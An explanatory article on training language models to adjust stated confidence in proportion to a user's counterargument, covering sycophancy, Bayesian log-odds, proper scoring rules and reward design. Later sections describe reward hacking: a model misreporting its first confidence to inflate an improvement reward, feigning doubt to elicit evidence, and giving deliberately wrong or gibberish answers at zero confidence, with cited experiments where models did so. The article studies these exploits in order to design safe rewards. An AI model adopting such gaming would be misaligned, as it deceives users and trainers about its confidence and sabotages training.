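# Training language models to adjust their confidence in proportion to a counterargument

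## What an answer flip hides and a probability shows

When a user disputes an answer, a language model can keep the answer, drop it, or change the probability it states for it. Researchers have begun to train models with rewards that compare the size of that change with the strength of the user's counterargument. They hope to produce models that yield to good arguments but hold their position against mere insistence.

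Suppose a user describes a black bird in a field and asks whether it was a carrion crow or a rook. The model answers that it was a crow and gives this a probability of 0.80. Any message that disputes an answer the model has given is a *challenge*. If the user only replies "Are you sure?", that is a *bare challenge*, because it offers no new evidence or argument. The user might also add that the bird was feeding among thirty others, which makes a crow less likely because rooks are more sociable. A challenge that includes relevant evidence or argument like this is a *supported challenge*.

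A model *capitulates* when it lowers its confidence or changes its answer more than the challenge warrants, such as by falling to 0.50 on "Are you sure?" It is *stubborn* when it lowers its confidence less than the challenge warrants, such as by staying at 0.80 after hearing about the flock. The warranted change depends on the support available when the model reads the challenge. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, point out that credible evidence can favour the wrong answer and an unsupported assertion can happen to be true, so whether the answer proves correct is a poor test of any single update. Even if the bird turns out to be a crow, the model was right to lose some confidence when it heard about the flock.

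*Sycophancy* means giving a user's opinion more weight than its value as evidence justifies. It overlaps with capitulation but is not identical to it, since a model can also overreact to a web page or a search tool. Shapira and colleagues treat sycophancy as one fault in the general process of revising answers in light of new text, which is worth keeping. Not every adjustment to another person's view is sycophantic. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) note in *Pander Score* that a patient who changes her mind after a doctor's diagnosis has received evidence. Some researchers also use the word for praise and emotional validation. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) separates this "social" kind from the "substantive" kind, in which the model's judgment shifts. Only the substantive kind gives a trainer a shift to measure against the evidence.

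Part of the pull toward agreement comes from the way developers train assistants. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which response they will prefer, and the assistant then learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. In the preference data behind *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), matching the user's views was one of the features that best predicted which response people chose. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what follows. Let p be the share of responses that endorse a user's false belief before this training. Under light training the share changes by roughly

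β × p(1 − p) × (average reward for endorsing − average reward for correcting),

where β measures how hard the training pushes toward high reward. Agreement therefore spreads wherever the reward model scores endorsement higher on average, and it spreads little where the model already corrects nearly every false belief, because p(1 − p) is then close to zero. Approval training cannot be the whole cause, though. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that models fresh from next-word prediction already lean toward a claim placed in the prompt.

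### What a count of flips leaves out

The usual test for these faults is to challenge a model's answers and count the *answer flips*, the cases in which the model changes its answer. This count ignores how much the model's confidence changed. On a question with two possible answers, a fall from 0.95 to 0.55 in the probability the model gives its answer is not a flip, but a fall from 0.52 to 0.48 is. The first fall divides the odds (the probability that the answer is right divided by the probability that it is wrong) by about fifteen, from 19 to 1 down to 1.2 to 1, while the second reduces them by only about a seventh.

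Whether a model flips its answer depends on two quantities, which Yao and colleagues call the *gap* and the *push*. The gap is the log-probability of the model's own answer minus that of the answer the user suggests. The push is how much the user's message reduces that difference. The suggested answer can win only if the push is at least as large as the gap. A developer could therefore halve a model's flip rate by making it weigh the user's words more sensibly or by making it more confident in everything it says, and the flip rate would be the same either way.

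Ordinary language hides even smaller shifts. Botas and colleagues imagine an employee who is almost certain that a deal will fall through and whose boss is convinced that it will close. The employee tells him that it might not work out but that there is still hope. He has moved some way toward his boss's view without endorsing it, so a yes-or-no test would miss the shift. Counting flips also lumps justified changes of mind together with capitulations, a criticism that Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) share in *BASIL*.

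A *stated probability*, the model's estimate of how likely a claim is to be true, records these movements if the claim stays the same. Suppose the model first outputs "crow, 0.80" and, after a challenge, "rook, 0.70". A log of its confidence in its current answer shows a drop of ten points, but the probability of "it was a crow" has fallen from 0.80 to at most 0.30. If the second output had been "rook, 0.80", the log would show no change, although the odds on a crow would have fallen from 4:1 to 1:4 or lower. The probability must therefore refer to one fixed claim, "answer A is correct", before and after the challenge. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, require that when confidence is checked against the truth, the probability and the label "correct" or "incorrect" refer to the same answer.

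Measuring the probability of a fixed claim also works for questions with many possible answers. If a question has four options, the probability of answer A can fall to 0.40 and A can remain the best choice, while the other three share the remaining 0.60. The model would be right to keep answering A, and the probability would still show the drop.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Probability theory gives the size of the change that a message justifies. Write A for the claim that the answer is correct and m for the user's message. The *prior* is the probability of A before the message, the *posterior* its probability afterwards. Bayes' rule says that the posterior P(A | m) equals P(m | A) × P(A) / P(m). The same rule holds for "not A", and dividing one equation by the other cancels the awkward term P(m):

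P(A | m) / P(not A | m) = [P(A) / P(not A)] × [P(m | A) / P(m | not A)]

The posterior odds equal the prior odds multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the message is if the claim is true than if it is false. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the message should shift the logarithm of the odds (the *log-odds*) by exactly the logarithm of the likelihood ratio (the *weight of evidence*). Researchers often express both in *decibans*, ten times the base-10 logarithm, a unit that comes from Alan Turing's wartime work on German naval ciphers at Bletchley Park.

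The probability that the bird is a crow starts at 0.80, which is odds of 4 to 1, or about 6.0 decibans. A bare "Are you sure?" is weak evidence against that answer, because people who know something about birds are somewhat more likely to ask it when the answer is wrong. In this example, the question is 1.1 times as likely if the bird was not a crow, the remark about the flock is three times as likely, and a report of pale, bare skin at the base of the bill, which marks an adult rook, is eight times as likely. The last ratio would be higher if the user had seen the bird up close. Each row below starts again from 0.80.

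| User's message | Times likelier if "crow" is wrong | Weight of evidence | Odds on "crow" afterwards | Probability of "crow" | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | 1.1 | −0.4 decibans | 3.6 to 1 | 0.78 | crow |
| It was in a flock of thirty | 3 | −4.8 decibans | 4 to 3 | 0.57 | crow |
| Pale, bare skin at the bill | 8 | −9.0 decibans | 1 to 2 | 0.33 | rook |

Counting flips across these ideal responses would give a total of one, and a test that treats flips as failures would penalize the only response in which the model changed its answer for a good reason. The count would not include the flock example, where the model should lower its probability by 23 points but keep its answer. It would also leave out a model that fell to 0.55 after "Are you sure?", a shift of about 5 decibans when only 0.4 was warranted, and one that moved only to 0.78 after reading the description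 of the bill.

The same evidence changes a probability by different amounts depending on the prior. Three-to-one evidence against an answer lowers 0.95 to 0.86, 0.80 to 0.57 and 0.60 to 0.33. Only the last of these drops flips the answer, but each is a shift of 4.8 decibans in log-odds. Botas and colleagues chose the log-odds scale for this reason. On it, a move from 0.50 to 0.55 is less than 1 deciban, while a move from 0.95 to 0.99, though smaller in percentage points, is about 7.

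Weights of evidence add up when the messages are independent, meaning that once the true answer is known, hearing one message would not change how likely the other is. The flock and the bill together would come to −13.8 decibans and lower the probability of "crow" to about 0.14. If the user only repeats the remark about the flock, that adds almost no evidence, and the model should stay at 0.57.

### Calibration of the number and of its movement

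The arithmetic determines how far a probability should shift, but not whether the starting probability was right. A model is *calibrated* if its stated probabilities match how often the claims turn out true, so that about 80% of the claims it gives a probability of 0.80 are true. A common score for a single stated probability is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between that probability and the outcome (1 if the claim is true, 0 if false), so lower is better. A stated probability of 0.80 scores 0.04 if the claim is true and 0.64 if it is false. The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that a model gets the best expected score by stating the probability it actually assigns to the claim.

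Calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. If half the claims in a set are true, a model that assigns every claim a probability of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25, but its forecasts give no information about which claims are true. The ability to rank true claims above false ones is a separate property called *discrimination*.

Changes in probability need their own check. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) follow one fixed hypothesis while a model reads experimental results one at a time, and they treat each change in the model's log-odds as the weight it gave to that result. Among cases with similar starting beliefs, they then compare the odds that hypotheses were true after large updates with the odds after updates near zero. The slope of that relation, the *update slope*, measures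 how far the odds of truth change per unit of change in the model's stated log-odds. A slope of 1 means the updates are proportional. A slope below 1 means overreaction, so at 0.5 the model moves 10 decibans where the facts justify 5, and a slope above 1 means underreaction. Because the slope is an average, a model that gives in to bare challenges and resists supported ones could in principle score near 1 because the two faults offset each other.

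### Where the number comes from

All of this requires a number for the model's confidence, and Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, describe three main ways to get one. The simplest is to ask the model for a percentage or have it choose from a scale of phrases. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) offers ten classes, from "No chance" (0.0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1.0). Asking works with any model, including those whose owners provide only text, but the answers crowd at the extremes. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, notes that a prior already reported as 100% leaves no room to measure the effect of supporting evidence. Such a prior is no better for measuring opposing evidence, because a prior of exactly 1 has infinite log-odds and Bayes' rule never changes it. Jhang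 also asks for the prior and the posterior in separate calls, so the model can't see its first number when it gives its second.

Researchers with access to a model's output distribution can instead read the probabilities of tokens, the words or parts of words that the model predicts one at a time. If the question offers "A. crow" and "B. rook", the researcher takes the probabilities of the letters A and B at the point where the answer begins and rescales them to sum to 1. This gives a fine-grained number without asking the model for one, but it is the probability of a token rather than of the claim itself. In an open answer, "yes", "sure" and "absolutely" all affirm the same claim, and it is unclear how to treat the probability of "perhaps". The result also depends on the text that comes before the answer, which is why Kim and Kang insist on reporting that text.

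Repeated sampling estimates a model's confidence by asking the same question many times and counting how often it gives each answer. If the model writes "crow" in 80 of 100 independent runs, the estimate is 0.80. The count depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At a temperature near zero, the model gives the same answer almost every time and so seems certain of everything. Keeling and Street suggest that using a temperature of 1 and sampling from the full distribution distorts the estimate least. Atwell and colleagues also try a hybrid method that takes less compute, asking the model once how many times out of ten it would call the claim true.

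A probability can also be estimated from an answer in ordinary prose. Botas and colleagues have other language models read a response and judge how much its writer, if neutral about risk, would pay for a bet that returns one dollar if the claim is true. That price, in dollars, is the probability the response expresses, whether or not it contains a number.

Researchers disagree about what a stated probability reveals about the inside of the model. Keeling and Street doubt that any of the three methods reliably tracks a model's degree of belief, supposing it has one, and a model might be well calibrated only because it imitates the way a calibrated person talks. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence of a closer link. They found that Google's open model Gemma 3 27B forms a confidence signal as it processes its answer, before any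 request for a rating, and later uses that signal to state its number. The signal also accounts for variation in stated confidence that token probabilities don't explain. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) instead reports stated confidence that was close to useless on questions where simple classifiers reading the model's hidden activations could still tell right answers from wrong ones with some success. So the model may contain information about whether its answer is right that its stated number doesn't reflect.

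Atwell and colleagues avoid the dispute by treating stated probabilities as "behavioral commitments" and claiming nothing about internal states. That is probably enough for a user who has to act on the number. A trainer has less assurance, because rewarding the number may teach a model to report a signal it already has, or only to change the number as expected. A model could learn to go from 0.80 to 0.57 on hearing about the flock and still write in the next sentence that the bird was certainly a crow.

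## Theory: rewards that make an honest shift the best policy

Some natural ways to reward a stated probability train a model to misreport its confidence. Suppose the reward is the probability the model gave to the truth, so that "crow, 0.80" scores 0.80 if the bird was a crow and 0.20 if it was not. A model whose evidence supports 0.80 expects a reward of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 for saying so, but 0.80 for saying 1.00. The best policy is therefore to report any belief above 0.50 as certainty, and a model that learned this policy would respond to each counterargument by staying at 1 or dropping to 0.

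Proper scoring rules remove that incentive. Write S(p, y) for the reward on a stated probability p, where y is 1 if the claim turns out true and 0 if it turns out false. Write q for the probability that the claim deserves on the evidence the model has read. The rule is proper if the expected reward, q × S(p, 1) + (1 − q) × S(p, 0), is highest at p = q for every possible q, and strictly proper if every other report earns less. In this notation, with the sign of the Brier score reversed so that higher is better, the two best-known rules are:

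- Brier: S(p, y) = −(p − y)²
- logarithmic: S(p, 1) = ln p and S(p, 0) = ln(1 − p)

The probability q that the claim deserves describes a predictor's uncertainty, since the bird either was a crow or was not. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that once a model has given its answer, the answer is simply right or wrong, and that the uncertainty belongs to a predictor with limited information or computing time. In training, q is the share of exchanges in which the claim is true, among the many that the model cannot tell apart.

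The proof for the Brier score takes one line of algebra. The expected reward is

−[q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²] = −(p − q)² − q(1 − q).

The model cannot change the last term, and the squared term is zero only at p = q. A report 0.10 above or below q therefore lowers the expected reward by 0.01. For the logarithmic score, the slope of the expected reward with respect to p is (q − p)/(p(1 − p)), which is positive below q and negative above it, so the expected reward again peaks at p = q.

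The two rules differ most on confident mistakes. The penalty for reporting 0.99 on a false claim is 0.98 under the Brier score and 4.6 under the logarithmic score. At 0.9999, the Brier penalty is still just under 1, while the logarithmic penalty doubles to 9.2 and has no upper limit.

### From decisions to the Brier score

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives the square in the Brier score from a reward for good decisions about whether to answer. For a risk threshold t between 0 and 1, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If a model is right with probability q, its expected score from answering is q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t), which is above zero exactly when q is above t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points, so answering has a higher expected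 score than "I don't know" only if the model is more than 75% likely to be right.

Now let the model state a probability p, and let a fixed rule answer if p is at least t and abstain otherwise. Wu and colleagues rescale the points so that a correct answer earns 1 at every threshold, a wrong one −1, and an abstention 2t − 1. They then average over all thresholds from 0 to 1 with equal weight. A correct answer comes out at 2p − p² and a wrong one at −p². With y now standing for whether the answer is correct, both cases fit one formula:

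reward = y − (p − y)²

This equals one point for being correct plus the Brier score. The square comes from adding up the losses from wrong decisions. If the model is right with probability 0.80 but says 0.60, it makes the wrong decision only at thresholds between 0.60 and 0.80, where it abstains but should answer. At each such threshold t, it loses 2(0.80 − t) points on average. Over the whole range, the loss is 0.04, which is (0.80 − 0.60)².

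A reward for keeping or dropping an answer depends only on whether the model's confidence is above a single threshold, 0.50 on a question with two options. A model that ignores the remark about the flock therefore gets the same reward as one that correctly moves its confidence to 0.57.

The choice of thresholds also decides which errors matter most. Wu and colleagues' second version places more thresholds near 0 and 1, with a density proportional to 1/(t(1 − t)), and the average becomes a logarithmic reward. That density is even on the log-odds scale, so it puts as much weight between 0.50 and 0.75 as between 0.75 and 0.90, because each step triples the odds. A trainer who cares whether a model reports 0.95 or 0.99 has a reason to prefer this version. When the truth is 0.99, reporting 0.95 lowers the expected reward by 0.0016 under the Brier score and by about 0.025 under the logarithmic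 score.

Wu and colleagues first tried a more direct method, putting the threshold t in the prompt and drawing a new one at random for each training question. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, this way on mathematics problems. Its rates of refusals and wrong answers barely changed with t, and it refused too often even at t = 0, where a wrong answer carries no penalty. They attribute this to the noise that random thresholds add to training. Averaging over the thresholds inside the reward avoids that noise, because each stated probability is then rewarded for all of them at once. With the paper's methods, the same model did well on BeyondAIME, a set of hard competition problems. Being able to decline questions improved its ratio of right to wrong answers by 0.806 on a log scale, against 0.207 for OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.

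### Four ways to pay for two reports

In a disputed exchange, the model states a probability p₀ for a fixed claim, the user sends a message, and the model states a second probability p₁. Let q now be the justified probability of the claim after the message. In the running example, the model gives "crow" 0.80, the user mentions the flock, and q is 0.57. A trainer could reward this exchange in at least four ways.

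The simplest option is to score only the second report, with S(p₁, y). Because the rule is proper, the best second report is q. The first report doesn't affect the reward, so the model may say 0.80, 0.50 or anything else. The reward is also noisy, since the trainer learns only whether this one bird was a crow. A model that overreacts to the flock and says 0.45 scores 0.014 worse on average than one that says 0.57, but it scores better in the 43% of cases in which the bird was a rook. It takes about 270 such exchanges for the average difference to reach two standard errors.

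If the reward is S(p₀, y) + S(p₁, y), the first report affects it too. Given this message, a first report of 0.57 would have scored better than 0.80, but the model cannot know in advance what the user will say. Averaged over everything the user might say, the probability the claim deserves after the message equals the probability it deserved before, so 0.80 remains the best first report. If both reports are honest, the shift between them is the one Bayes' rule prescribes.

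A trainer who wants to reward the update itself might instead pay for the improvement, S(p₁, y) − S(p₀, y). With the Brier score, the q(1 − q) terms cancel and the expected payment is

(p₀ − q)² − (p₁ − q)².

The model gains reward if the second report is closer to q than the first was, and loses reward if it is further away. After a bare "Are you sure?", where q is 0.78, staying close to q earns almost nothing, and falling from 0.80 to 0.55 loses about 0.05. For a given p₀, this directly penalizes capitulation.

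The last option needs no outcome at all. If the trainer knows the weight of evidence w that the message carries (the next section takes up where such a number could come from), the trainer can penalize the squared gap between the shift in log-odds and w:

−[log-odds(p₁) − log-odds(p₀) − w]²

A single exchange is then enough to penalize the model for staying at 0.80 after the evidence about the flock, because the reward doesn't depend on what the bird actually was. But the penalty applies only to the change in confidence, not to the accuracy of the first report. A model that moves from 0.99 to 0.97 earns full marks whatever the bird was, and so does one that moves from 0.30 to 0.125.

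The table gives the expected payments for four patterns of response to the flock, with natural logarithms in the last column.

| First and second report | Second report only | Both reports | Improvement | Gap from the weight of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80, then 0.57 (proportional) | −0.24 | −0.54 | 0.05 | 0.0 |
| 0.80, then 0.80 (stubborn) | −0.30 | −0.59 | 0.00 | −1.2 |
| 0.80, then 0.30 (capitulating) | −0.32 | −0.62 | −0.02 | −1.3 |
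| 0.05, then 0.57 (false start) | −0.24 | −0.76 | 0.27 | −18.7 |

The first three rows are in the right order in every column. The fourth row shows the problem with the improvement reward, which is five times as high for the false start as for the honest exchange.

Outcome scores and the evidence penalty also favor different second reports when the first report is an honest mistake. Suppose the model says 0.80 although its evidence supports only 0.60. After the flock, the claim deserves 0.33. An outcome score pushes the second report to 0.33, a shift of 9 decibans from 0.80 when the new evidence justifies only 4.8. That would look like capitulation to anyone who saw only the two reports. The evidence penalty is smallest at 0.57, which is a proportional shift from the wrong starting point. A trainer who wants both accurate confidence and proportional shifts can score the first report on the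 outcome and the shift on the weight of evidence. These goals don't conflict, because a model can shift by the right amount from any starting point.

Rounding causes a smaller problem for the evidence penalty. Three-to-one evidence in favour of a claim should raise a model's confidence from 0.99 to 0.997, but a model that states whole percentages can only repeat 0.99 or claim certainty. Rounding errors are smallest in log-odds near the middle of the scale, so if nothing else constrains the first report, the model loses least by starting there.

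### When the model chooses its own starting point

The improvement reward works as long as p₀ is outside the model's control. But reinforcement learning over a whole conversation usually credits every part of it with the rewards that arrive later, so the model can learn to increase its reward by misreporting p₀. The expected reward, (p₀ − q)² − (p₁ − q)², grows as p₀ moves further from q. A model whose credence in "crow" is 0.80 could first report 0.00, wait for "Are you sure?" and then report 0.78, for an expected reward of 0.61. Honestly reporting 0.80 and then 0.78 would yield 0.0004. With the logarithmic score, the gain from misreporting p₀ is unbounded.

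Adding more turns does not help. If the trainer pays the improvement at each turn, the payments over a conversation with reports p₀, p₁, …, p_T add up to

[S(p₁, y) − S(p₀, y)] + [S(p₂, y) − S(p₁, y)] + … + [S(p_T, y) − S(p_{T−1}, y)] = S(p_T, y) − S(p₀, y).

The scores of all reports between the first and the last cancel. If the first report is fixed, only the last one affects the reward, so the model could give in to every bare challenge along the way without losing reward, provided it recovered by the end. Adding a reward of S(p₀, y) for the first report does not fix this, because it cancels the remaining −S(p₀, y) and leaves only the final score.

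If the trainer gives weight a to the first report's score and weight b to the improvement, the total reward is (a − b) × S(p₀, y) + b × S(p₁, y). An honest first report is the best policy only if a is larger than b. If a equals b, the first report doesn't affect the reward, and if a is smaller than b, the model can increase its expected reward by giving a false first report.

One remedy is to freeze the first turn, either by taking p₀ from a fixed copy of the model or by leaving the first turn out of the training update. The improvement reward then has the same best second report as a plain score on p₁, but nothing keeps the trained model's own first reports calibrated once it has to make them itself. The other remedy is to reward every turn with its full score, S(p₀, y) + S(p₁, y) + …, so that a worse score on one report never raises the reward for another.

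Rewarding the model at every turn still assumes that the user's next message does not depend on the confidence it has just stated, but in a real conversation it may. Suppose the model is 80% confident that a bird is a crow. A user who reads "crow, 0.80" accepts it and adds nothing, while a user who reads "crow, 0.60" checks the bird's bill and settles the matter. An honest model has an expected Brier penalty of 0.16 on each of two turns, or 0.32 in total. A model that understates its confidence has an expected penalty of 0.20 on the first turn and almost none on the second, because its feigned doubt led the user to provide better evidence. A trainer can prevent this by writing the challenges in advance or by using a simulated user who never sees the stated confidence, although the people who later use the model will see it.

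### Getting paid to be wrong

So far the model has only had to judge a fixed claim. In most training the model also chooses the answer, so it can change the probability it is asked to estimate. It can give an answer that is certainly wrong, report zero confidence in it, and be perfectly calibrated. Under the Brier or logarithmic score alone, that policy earns 0, the highest possible reward.

Under the logarithmic score, adding a point for a correct answer does not always make an honest answer the best choice. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence still earns 0. A model that is right half the time and reports 50% confidence earns an average of 0.5 from the correctness point and ln 0.5 = −0.69 from the score, a total of −0.19. Under the Brier score, the same model loses only 0.25 on average, so its total is 0.25. More generally, an honest model that is right with probability q earns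 an average of q² from the correctness point plus the Brier score, and q² rises with q.

Under the logarithmic version, giving up has a higher expected reward than answering honestly whenever the model's chance of being right is below about 0.65. A sound challenge can push the model below that threshold. Before the user mentions the flock, an honest "crow, 0.80" has an expected reward of about 0.30. Afterwards, an honest "crow, 0.57" has an expected reward of −0.11, so the model would do better to name a bird it knows to be wrong with zero confidence. In a log of answer flips, this would look like capitulation to the user, but the model would be exploiting the reward. Requiring the second report to be about the claim made in the first turn prevents this, since the model can no longer swap the claim for a worse one.

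Damani and colleagues, whose training method RLCR combines a correctness point with the Brier score, prove when such a combination is safe. At every stated confidence p, the correctness reward must be at least as large as the extra penalty for a right answer compared with a wrong one. For the Brier score, this penalty is (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p, which never exceeds 1, so a reward of one point is enough. For the logarithmic score, it is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches zero, so no finite correctness reward is enough.

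They also built a small task to test whether a model would find the exploit. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five outcomes and had to predict the next draw, with the option of answering −1 at zero confidence. Since the draws revealed little, an honest prediction usually had a low chance of being correct. After training on 10,000 examples, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with the Brier reward predicted 34.4% of the draws correctly. With the logarithmic reward, the model answered −1 on nearly every question, which gave it zero accuracy and a perfect calibration score. The logarithmic reward created the same incentive on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs, but the model did not act on it there, and accuracy was 59.5%, against 62.1% with the Brier reward.

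### Which rewards are safe

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this behaviour "confidence reward hacking" and work out exactly which rewards encourage it. They describe any reward of this type by two functions of the stated confidence c, where f(c) is the reward for a correct answer and g(c) is the reward for a wrong one. A reward is non-hackable if higher confidence raises f and lowers g, reporting the true probability maximises expected reward, and an honest model's expected reward rises with its chance of being right.

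A correctness point plus a logarithmic score breaks the last condition. Suppose an honest model with a 30% chance of being right has a higher expected reward than an honest model with a 60% chance. Then the better model can answer properly half the time, write gibberish the other half, and report 0.30 every time. It is perfectly calibrated and gets a higher expected reward than it would by always trying. Tan and colleagues warn that a model may do this only on some questions, and that a trainer may miss it if overall accuracy still rises.

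Their main theorem reduces the test to something that a trainer can check by hand. For a proper rule, the slope of the honest model's expected reward at confidence c turns out to be f(c) − g(c), the difference between what a right and a wrong answer earn there. Since f rises and g falls, this difference is smallest at the bottom of the scale. A proper reward is therefore non-hackable if, as confidence approaches zero, a right answer still earns at least as much as a wrong one. (If f and g do not change with confidence, as when the trainer pays only for correctness, the reward passes in a weaker sense: it gives no reason to cheat and no reason to be calibrated either.)

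A correctness point plus k times the Brier score gives 1 − k for a right answer at zero confidence and 0 for a wrong one, so it is safe up to k = 1 and hackable beyond that. The Brier score alone fails because it gives −1 and 0. Adding any positive amount of the logarithmic score also fails, because the reward for a right answer falls toward minus infinity as confidence approaches zero. In practice, a small amount can be harmless. In the experiments of Tan and colleagues, the lowest confidence a model could express was 1/202. With a logarithmic weight of 1/ln 202, about 0.19, a wrong answer gets a higher reward than a right one at the same confidence only below 1/203.

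Tan and colleagues prove that the non-hackable rewards, counting the weaker kind, are exactly those that come from averaging the answer-or-abstain points over some distribution of thresholds, plus constants that do not favour wrong answers. The resulting reward depends on how the points are scaled before averaging. With equal weight on all thresholds, Wu and colleagues' rescaled points give the correctness point plus the Brier score. The original points, which subtract t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, give a different non-hackable reward, f(c) = c and g(c) = c + ln(1 − c), which Tan and colleagues call the Brier-log hybrid. It is close to half the Brier version at low confidence and punishes confident errors as severely as the logarithmic score does.

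To see whether models exploit the unsafe rewards in practice, Tan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct with each reward on four datasets: two of mathematics problems (BigMath and DeepMath-103K), HotpotQA, and a version of HotpotQA with two source texts per question removed at random, so that some questions lacked the facts needed to answer them. Smaller sets of the same experiments on Qwen 3 4B and Google's Gemma 4 E2B gave broadly similar results. The table gives the Qwen 2.5 model's accuracy in percent on some of the datasets, split by difficulty.

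| Reward | Non-hackable? | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, hard | Modified HotpotQA, easy | Modified HotpotQA, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | weakly | 32.3 | 41.9 | 62.7 | 21.0 |
| Brier score only | no | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Correctness + logarithmic | no | 27.5 | 0.0 | 20.2 | 2.0 |
| Correctness + 2 × Brier | no | 31.9 | 0.0 | 53.0 | 9.6 |
| Correctness + 0.19 × logarithmic | above 1/203 | 31.4 | 42.6 | 62.7 | 20.9 |
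| Correctness + Brier | yes | 31.2 | 39.8 | 63.2 | 20.3 |
| Brier-log hybrid | yes | 31.7 | 29.2 | 61.1 | 19.2 |

Without a correctness point, the model gave up almost everywhere. With a correctness point and an unsafe score, it gave up selectively, and on the modified HotpotQA the pattern follows the theory closely. When the Brier score is doubled, giving up becomes the better choice if the chance of success is below 50%. Accuracy under this reward fell by about a sixth on the easy questions and by more than half on the hard ones. The logarithmic reward has a higher cut-off, near 65%, and reduced accuracy more at every difficulty level. By the end of training, the model was answering some questions with "Unknown" at zero confidence.

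The mathematics results fit the theory less closely. On DeepMath, both of these rewards drove accuracy to zero, even on easy problems. On the hard BigMath problems, which the model solved only a third of the time, doubling the Brier score should have rewarded it for giving up, but accuracy hardly changed. A model with an incentive to cheat evidently does not always learn to, and Tan and colleagues leave open what decides whether it does. A safe reward does not guarantee good training either, because the theorem describes the best policy, and a training run may stop well short of it. The Brier-log hybrid meets every condition of the theorem, yet on DeepMath it left the model's accuracy 30% to 43% lower than rewarding only correctness did.

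Strictly proper rewards all make the true probability the best report, but they penalize other reports differently. Under the correctness point plus k times the Brier score, a model that says c when the truth is p loses k(p − c)², whether c is too high or too low. Under the hybrid, a model with a 60% chance of being right loses 0.077 by saying 0.80 and 0.038 by saying 0.40, so the penalty for overstating by 20 points is about twice that for understating by 20. Tan and colleagues construct a family of safe rewards, ranging from lenient on overconfidence to lenient on underconfidence, and the models' errors tended to lean the same way as the rewards. The exception was Qwen 3 4B on DeepMath, which often broke the required answer format.

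Their models answered single questions and never faced a challenge, but the same asymmetry would apply to a second report. A model that is unsure how much weight a counterargument deserves will tend to lower its confidence in a disputed answer too far if understating has the smaller penalty, which is capitulation, and will tend toward stubbornness if overstating does. The Brier score penalizes errors of the same size in probability equally, even when they differ in decibans. If the right value is 0.90, reports of 0.81 and 0.99 receive the same expected penalty, but the lower one is off by 3.2 decibans and the higher one by 10.4.

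## Theory: what fixes the right size of an update

An outcome score and an evidence penalty both need an outside standard for how large an update should be. The outcome score requires exchanges whose answers the trainer knows. The evidence penalty requires a weight for each message, which users don't supply. A trainer can look for a standard in four places.

| Standard | What it needs | What it measures | How it fails |
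|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes over many exchanges | Known answers and a supply of challenges | How often the claim was true after such challenges in training | Real users may object to different answers |
| An artificial task | A program that generates evidence with known probabilities | Distance from the exact Bayesian answer | The skill may not carry over to ordinary arguments |
| The model's own likelihoods | Extra questions to the model, no answers | Agreement among the model's numbers | The numbers can agree and all be wrong |
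| Scored arguments | A judge or classifier and a rule for adding scores | How good the arguments look to the judge | Quality is not weight of evidence |

### Outcomes teach the training mix

Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly and gives each answer a probability of 0.80. Simulated users then object, without giving a reason, to 60% of the wrong answers and 30% of the right ones. Among 100 answers, the 80 right ones draw 24 objections and the 20 wrong ones draw 12. Since 24 of the 36 answers that draw objections are right, the model's average score under a proper scoring rule is highest if it lowers its confidence in those answers to 0.67. In odds, 4 to 1 becomes 2 to 1, because an objection is twice as likely when the answer is wrong. The model should also raise its confidence to 0.875 in the 64 answers that draw no objection, since 56 of them are right.

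The wording of the objection doesn't affect this calculation. "Are you sure?" provided 0.4 decibans of evidence in the crow example and provides 3 here, because these users object more selectively. Whoever writes the simulated users sets that value, perhaps without noticing. Each row below starts from 0.80.

| Objections to wrong answers | Objections to right answers | Best confidence after an objection | Shift |
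|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 0.67 | −3.0 decibans |
| 45% | 45% | 0.80 | 0 |
| 10% | 60% | 0.96 | +7.8 decibans |
| 90% | 5% | 0.18 | −12.6 decibans |

In the first row, two thirds of the objecting users are mistaken, but the model should still lower its confidence. An objection is evidence against an answer as long as the mistaken share of objections is below the model's own accuracy, here 80%. Above that share, outcome scoring trains the model to become more confident when someone disagrees. This makes the model stubborn in the third row, where 48 of every 50 objections are mistaken. In the fourth row, 18 of every 22 objections are correct, so the model learns to capitulate, dropping its confidence to 0.18 when a user says only "Are you sure?"

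Both models are perfectly calibrated on the users they trained with, but not on users who behave differently. If real users behave as in the first row, the model trained on mistaken users loses 0.09 in expected Brier score per objection compared with the best response, and the model trained on correct users loses 0.24. A model that ignored every objection and stayed at 0.80 would lose only 0.02, so training on a badly chosen mix of users can do more harm than not training on challenges at all.

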